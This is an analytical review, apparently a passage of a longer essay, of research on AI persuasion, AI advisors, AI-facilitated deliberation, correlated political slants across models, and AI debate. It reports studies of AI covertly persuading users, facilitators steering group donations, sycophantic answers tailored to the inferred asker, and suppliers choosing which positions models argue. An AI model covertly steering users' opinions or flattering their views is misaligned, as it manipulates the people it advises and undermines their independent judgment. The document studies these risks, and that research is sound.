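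*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), citing CBS, reports that one campaign heard back from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, so these conversations probably didn't decide the result.

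A higher figure comes from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells the technology. He says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also says the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per 100 texts. Both statements could be true if campaigns text the same voter several times, or if many replies never turn into a conversation.

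Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results as well. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races.

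This is weak evidence about advisors. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error from some other cause could hide a one-point gain from advertising. Most of the money also went to AI-made videos, which viewers cannot question or argue with. The result does suggest that cheap AI production has not given campaigns a decisive advantage. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reached a similar conclusion about 2024, when the wave of AI misinformation that many people expected did not arrive.

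Governments that run covert influence campaigns have done no better, on the public record. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on such operations, which covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, so the record may leave out the most skillful ones. But the people running these campaigns had strong motives and few scruples, and they still failed to attract an audience.

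Simon concludes that winning people's attention is generally harder than persuading them. Linch gives this record more weight than the experiments, so he puts current AI between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would place it at or above professional level. They may even understate AI's ability, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting it lie as freely as a real manipulator would. Linch still thinks, with moderate uncertainty, that if AI already matched professionals at persuasion in the broad sense, its effects on the world would be easier to see.

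His estimate makes sense if persuasion includes getting attention, since a good salesperson has to find customers as well as convince them. It is less useful for judging advisors, because their users come to them. People who ask for advice may also act on it quickly. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less.

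The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. It left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. An advisor can therefore influence what people do without much changing what they believe about the world, and a survey of their beliefs would not detect that influence.

### Reach and retention in numbers

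A short calculation shows why the same AI could be a feeble campaigner and a powerful advisor. The average change across a population is

share who engage × effect on each of them × share of the effect that remains.

Suppose a campaign texts every resident of a city about the car ban a month before the vote, and an AI chatbot answers the 1.7% who reply. Assume the chatbot has an effect of 13 points on each of them, as in the expert study, and that 40% of the effect remains a month later, roughly as in the Levers experiments. The average resident then moves by 0.017 × 13 × 0.4, or about 0.09 points.

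Now suppose the city holds a deliberation period in which 95% of residents discuss the ban with an AI advisor that argues for it. The table shows the result if these conversations take place one month before the vote, and if they take place ten months before, in which case only 14% of the effect remains by the vote. It also shows the result if the advisor never argues openly and has only the covert effect that Velez and colleagues measured, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points.

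| Case | Share who engage | Effect on each person (points) | Share remaining | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text campaign, one month before the vote | 1.7% | 13 | 40% | 0.09 |
| Open advice, one month before | 95% | 13 | 40% | 4.9 |
| Open advice, ten months before | 95% | 13 | 14% | 1.7 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, up to the vote | 95% | 0.85 | all | 0.8 |

In the earlier example of a close vote, about 47% of residents supported the ban. The text campaign would add little more than one supporter per thousand residents. Open advice a month before the vote would raise support to nearly 55%, and the ban would pass. The same advice given ten months earlier would raise support to just under 50%, and the ban would narrowly fail.

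Almost all of the difference between the text campaign and the advisor comes from the share of people who engage, which is 56 times as large for the advisor. Doubling an AI's persuasiveness would matter much less. The calculation also overestimates the text campaign's effect, because it treats every reply as a full 14-minute conversation, and most people who reply don't stay that long.

In the covert case, Velez and colleagues measured a tiny effect on each person, but spread across nearly everyone, it would move the city about nine times as much as the text campaign. Their estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, but a small effect on each user is not by itself a reason to ignore an advisor that everyone uses.

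These figures depend on the advisor trying to persuade every resident to take the same side. An advisor that set out both sides fairly would move some people towards the ban and others away from it, and the average might hardly change. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to consult an advisor respond like paid study participants. People who choose to consult one might be more open to its arguments, or they might care more about the issue and already have firm opinions.

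How much influence lasts also depends heavily on when people make their final decision. Organizers could ask people to stop consulting advisors some months before they vote, which would remove most of the influence of any recent conversation. But nobody has shown that misleading advice fades faster than honest advice, so people might lose much of what they had learned as well as much of what had misled them.

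### Consultation over many years

The calculation covers one conversation per person, or two months of small remarks. During a reflection period, people might return to the same question many times, and the result would depend on whether the effects add up.

Suppose a resident discusses the future of her city with her advisor every ten months for ten years, which makes 12 conversations. Each moves her by 12.9 points at first and leaves 1.9 points ten months later. If those remainders never fade any further and simply add up, she will have moved by 12 × 1.9, or about 23 points, by the end. But if whatever is left keeps shrinking to 14% of its size every ten months, the amount remaining just before each new conversation levels off at

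12.9 × 0.14 ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 2.1 points.

The first result would transform public opinion, while the second would barely change it. Existing follow-ups are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth, because they measured the remaining effects of past conversations only once, and within ten months.

Both versions assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. The resident will have heard the advisor's best arguments by then. She may also have caught it in mistakes and trust it less, as people in the quiz study seemed to do with Claude. But ten years of useful help might make her trust it more than participants in an experiment trust an advisor they have just met.

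Participants in the follow-up studies went back to families, friends and news sources that the AI had not influenced, and these probably pulled many of them back towards their old opinions. If nearly everyone consults advisors that lean the same way, a person's friends and neighbors will have moved in the same direction too. Her change of mind might then last longer than any follow-up has found, because the people she talks to would reinforce it.

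No experiment has tested repeated, open consultation over years. The longest study of covert persuasion lasted eight weeks, and Kirk and colleagues studied four weeks of daily conversations but did not test persuasion. Evidence from campaigns and influence operations cannot replace such an experiment, since it mostly concerns AI trying to get the attention of people who did not ask for it.

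## When one advisor speaks to a whole society

A resident's friends and neighbors would move in the same direction as she does only if their advisors had a shared slant, meaning a bias that is the same in every copy of an advisor. A shared slant is also the main reason AI advisors could move a society more than human advisors do, even if they were no more persuasive in a single conversation. Human advisors' prejudices partly cancel out, while how much AI advisors' slants cancel out depends on how closely the advisors are related.

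### How slants average out

Suppose a city has M advisors, each advising an equal share of the residents. An advisor's slant is how many points it moves its average user for or against the car ban beyond what the evidence supports. The slants vary around zero with standard deviation s, and any two have correlation r. The average of the M slants is how far the city's average opinion moves beyond what the evidence supports.

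To find the variance of that average, add M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by M²:

[M × s² + M(M − 1) × rs²] ÷ M² = s²[r + (1 − r)/M].

The term (1 − r)/M comes from the advisors' individual quirks and shrinks as their number grows, while r comes from what they have in common and stays the same however many there are. For s = 2 points, the table gives the city's typical slant, the square root of this variance.

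| Number of advisors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 2 |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each advisor has a typical slant of 2 points in either direction. If 10,000 advisors are independent, their slants almost cancel out in the average. If their slants have a correlation of only 0.1, the average has a typical slant of 0.63 points, about the same as with 10 independent advisors. If all 10,000 are copies of one system, the full 2 points remain.

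In the earlier example of a close vote, each point of slant would move about 1.6% of voters across the middle of the scale. Among a million voters, the typical effect would be about 300 votes with independent advisors, 10,000 with a correlation of 0.1, and 32,000 with copies of one system.

The correlation between human advisors' slants is unlikely to be zero, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and journalists in a capital city read each other's work. If it is 0.1, copies of one AI system would typically move the city about three times as far as equally persuasive human advisors. In a country where everyone gets their news from one state broadcaster, the correlation may already be close to 1 without AI.

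Advisors can all push people in the same direction without sharing a slant. If the ban would clearly reduce asthma attacks, every good advisor should say so, and their agreement would help the city. The formula covers only influence beyond what the evidence supports. On questions of value, people will disagree about when influence goes beyond that point.

### The power of suppliers

The calculation assumes that slants are accidental, but a company can also choose them. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. First, the richest campaigns, corporations and governments could get the best systems. Second, even if everyone had equal access, they write, "power could flow not to the users of persuasive AI but to its suppliers", because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for.

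Suppose the campaigns for and against the car ban both pay for the same model, and it writes a vigorous case for the ban but a hedged case against it. The campaigns have equal access, yet the company that makes the model has given the ban's supporters an advantage. The company could do the same through residents' private advisors, where nobody would see the two cases side by side.

Hackenburg and colleagues also consider a more hopeful outcome, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and local activists compete with well-funded rivals. That would make the users of AI more equal, but it would not reduce the suppliers' power and might increase it, because more public argument would pass through their models.

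### AI mediators and facilitators

During a reflection period, people would also deliberate in groups, and an AI could make public deliberation much faster by running the discussion or drafting its conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation that rewrote the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

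Much of the research on AI mediation starts from the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks the winner. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

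The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

It is unclear whether the mediator itself shifted people's views. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that participants' positions tended to move towards the majority view. But Tessler and colleagues say the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, so a bias towards the majority in the text is an unlikely cause. Ordinary pressure to agree may explain the movement better. In a representative British sample, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. Either good arguments or a biased mediator would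 produce that pattern.

The designer of a mediator also decides how to combine people's views. Suppose three residents would rate one statement 90, 80 and 10 out of 100, and another 60, 60 and 50. A rule that weighs everyone equally picks the first, while one that counts only the least satisfied person's score picks the second. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used rules of both kinds. Critics also object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted to structure deliberation around consensus.

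In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an AI changes what groups decide. They put 879 people into groups of three and had them divide $7,200 in real donations among charities. In each of three rounds, a group discussed three charities by text for five minutes before its members made their final allocations. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarized the discussion, and one with an AI that watched for problems such as agreement without reasons.

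Neither AI detectably increased agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed closely without help. But both AIs shifted money away from the Global Fund for Women, which received 3.8 percentage points less of the budget with the summarizing AI than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the other AI. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated and formalized unusual proposals from participants, which made the proposed amounts seem like natural starting points.

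This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, but chance would rarely produce such a strong result even across nine comparisons. The 5.5 points are an average over many groups, so they reflect the part of the facilitator's influence that did not cancel out. If a country used the same facilitator in every local meeting, all the meetings might shift in a similar way, whereas the quirks of thousands of human chairs would partly offset one another.

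Participants' shares of the conversation were no more equal with an AI facilitator than before, though participants preferred having one and many said it made sure everyone was heard. The AI also wrote more than the people did. The summarizing AI wrote 186 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 128. In the smaller experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words and the people about 100.

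AI facilitation can also improve a group's judgment. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. The AI, which did not have the candidates' ratings, summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement. With its help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

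Some of this gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. A group with two correct members and one mistaken member counted as a failure, and groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. But when the AI addressed the whole group, members also shared more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), likewise found that even the member who shared the fewest new facts shared more when the group had an AI facilitator.

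An AI that doesn't know the answer can't deliberately lead a group to it, but the charity experiment shows that a facilitator with no preferred outcome can still shift a decision. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested a stricter design. Some participants talked with an AI about their own views before meeting in groups of three, and if they asked it for facts, it told them to search for themselves. Such an AI has fewer chances to steer people, but the group still depends on the information and views its members bring. In 53% of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, no two members held opposing views.

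An AI can broaden a discussion by introducing arguments collected from people. For *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) collected arguments about AI in healthcare from 66 experts in politics, universities and civil society. A bot checked three times during each ten-minute group chat which of these arguments were missing, and introduced one each time. Across two experiments with 4,397 people, groups with the bot mentioned about 5% to 13% more distinct arguments than groups without it, depending on how the researchers presented the bot. In the first experiment, the average was 14.7 without the bot and 16.2 with it.

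In the second experiment, however, people generally felt that discussions with the bot were less representative, even though the bot had broadened them. Participants also credited the charity facilitators with inclusiveness that was not evident in the transcripts. Their feelings were a poor guide in both cases, so organizers who choose AI facilitators by satisfaction surveys could easily choose the wrong one.

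*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that although a mediator can read thousands of opinions, people still have to find time to write them and to return as the discussion develops. Delegation would solve that problem but defeat much of the purpose of a reflection period, because people would no longer work through the arguments themselves. If the representatives were copies of one model, a shared slant could also affect every side of the discussion.

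### Whether AI makes people think alike

Models from different companies tend to make the same arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in *The New York Times*, and had models from five companies answer the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer trying for total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, while others discussed religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

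The newspaper had invited its contributors and probably looked for people who would disagree, so ordinary citizens might be less varied. The models also did better when the researchers asked them for diverse answers. Together, the five models then produced 98% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but missed about a third of those that only one writer had made. That gap could be harmful during a reflection period, because a moral idea that most people will eventually accept may start as an argument that only one person is making.

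People who write with AI may also become more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites a finding by Padmakumar and He that different authors wrote more similar content when they used a model trained on human feedback. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites other studies in which AI assistance made people's ideas and style more similar.

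It is less clear that AI makes people's opinions more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with a model from one of six companies. Most discussed policy proposals with a model that had not been told to persuade them, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies balanced material and discusses it in small groups. On American political questions, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on a 0 to 10 scale after the AI conversations, but had fallen by 0.13 in the polls.

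The rise was not clearly larger than in the control group, so the safest conclusion is that talking with AI did not bring people together as talking with other citizens had. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, though they did not test this. By contrast, in the computer simulation in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an AI instructed to be neutral pulled the views of like-minded groups towards the middle.

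The shared-slant formula describes a whole population shifting in one direction without its members becoming more alike. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models moved average opinion in similar ways, with no reliable differences between them, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, which suggests that much of what the models had in common was useful information. However, half of the 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, a subject in which every supplier has its own interests.

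### Slants that companies share

Tests of political bias also find that most companies' models lean the same way. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and the eighth, Grok, scored slightly right of center on average.

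Language models lean the same way on some political issues but not on others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 issues. If each leaning were decided by a coin toss, all nine would match on only about one issue in 256. On the other 16 issues, a user could have found at least one model that did not share the others' leaning. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) adds that a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

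A model's lean also depends on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 questions that most divided the parties, but told the models that the person asking was a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Introducing the person as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, apparently because the models were already answering as if the questioner wanted Democratic-leaning answers.

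These were answers to survey questions, so they do not show how far a model would move its users. They do suggest that advisors would not all push a city in one direction if they knew their users' politics. This would reduce the city's average slant, but many residents would hear their existing opinions repeated.

Different companies' models may also share factual mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. However, 0.77 is not a suitable value for r in the formula, because all three models were forecasting the same yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

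Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website that Aguirre co-founded. After ChatGPT's launch, the site's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect if people were getting closer to the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than a resident would have to trust her advisor.

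More accurate models may make less independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, and found that more accurate models did so more often. If this also holds for the advice people rely on, then as AI improves, a second opinion from another company's model will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

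### Rival advisors

The usual remedy for a slanted advisor is a rival that criticizes it and supplies the evidence it left out. Researchers study a formal version in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, questioned either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI advisor that argued for a randomly chosen answer, and then judged the claims again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single advisor, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

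People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single advisor, compared with 8.6% of debates. For skeptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance.

The single advisor in this experiment was wrong about half the time, which most real advisors would not be. Rahman and colleagues' figures make a fairer comparison possible. People ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the advisor argued for the truth and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If the advisor is right in a share p of cases, the expected accuracy is

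0.84p + 0.37(1 − p),

which reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. An advisor that is right more often than that would do better than debate on average. Debate is most valuable when people do not know how reliable their advisor is, or when it misleads them on a few questions that matter.

A newer experiment used more capable debaters and less familiar subjects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single advisor made no detectable difference. The improvement is large, but guessing between two answers would yield 50%. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Less capable AI judges did not reliably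 benefit from debate, so an organizer could not safely let them choose the winner.

Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they had no time to read in full. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and one study found that it helps only when debaters are better than the judge at identifying the right answer. Rival advisors may therefore be more useful on questions about traffic or pollution, where they have read more than the resident, than on questions about what she should value.

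In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were copies of the same model, which shows that a shared slant does not make debate useless. The researchers assigned the copies to opposite sides, so each had a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Commercial advisors are not assigned opposite sides. A resident who consults a second company's advisor may hear the same opinion again and take it as confirmation. Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and they agree, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1. If they always make the same errors, the odds are still 4 to 1, the same as with one advisor, even though the resident is more confident.

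Rival models that lean the same way may also argue the other side less well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they defend a position they already favor. The judges were AI models, so people might respond differently. If people respond the same way, and every available model favors the car ban, the model assigned to oppose it will tend to argue less persuasively, and the audience may wrongly conclude that the case against the ban is weaker than it is.

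Assigning opposite sides also leaves whoever chose the question with influence over the debate. Two advisors can argue thoroughly about whether to ban cars without mentioning a congestion charge. The five models in the newspaper study shared many such omissions, and a debate between them could not correct an omission that both sides made. Organizers could reduce this problem by first collecting arguments from people who disagree, much as Vuk and colleagues did for their bot. Whoever compiled the list of arguments would take over some of the supplier's influence, but the public could at least read the list and ask what was missing.
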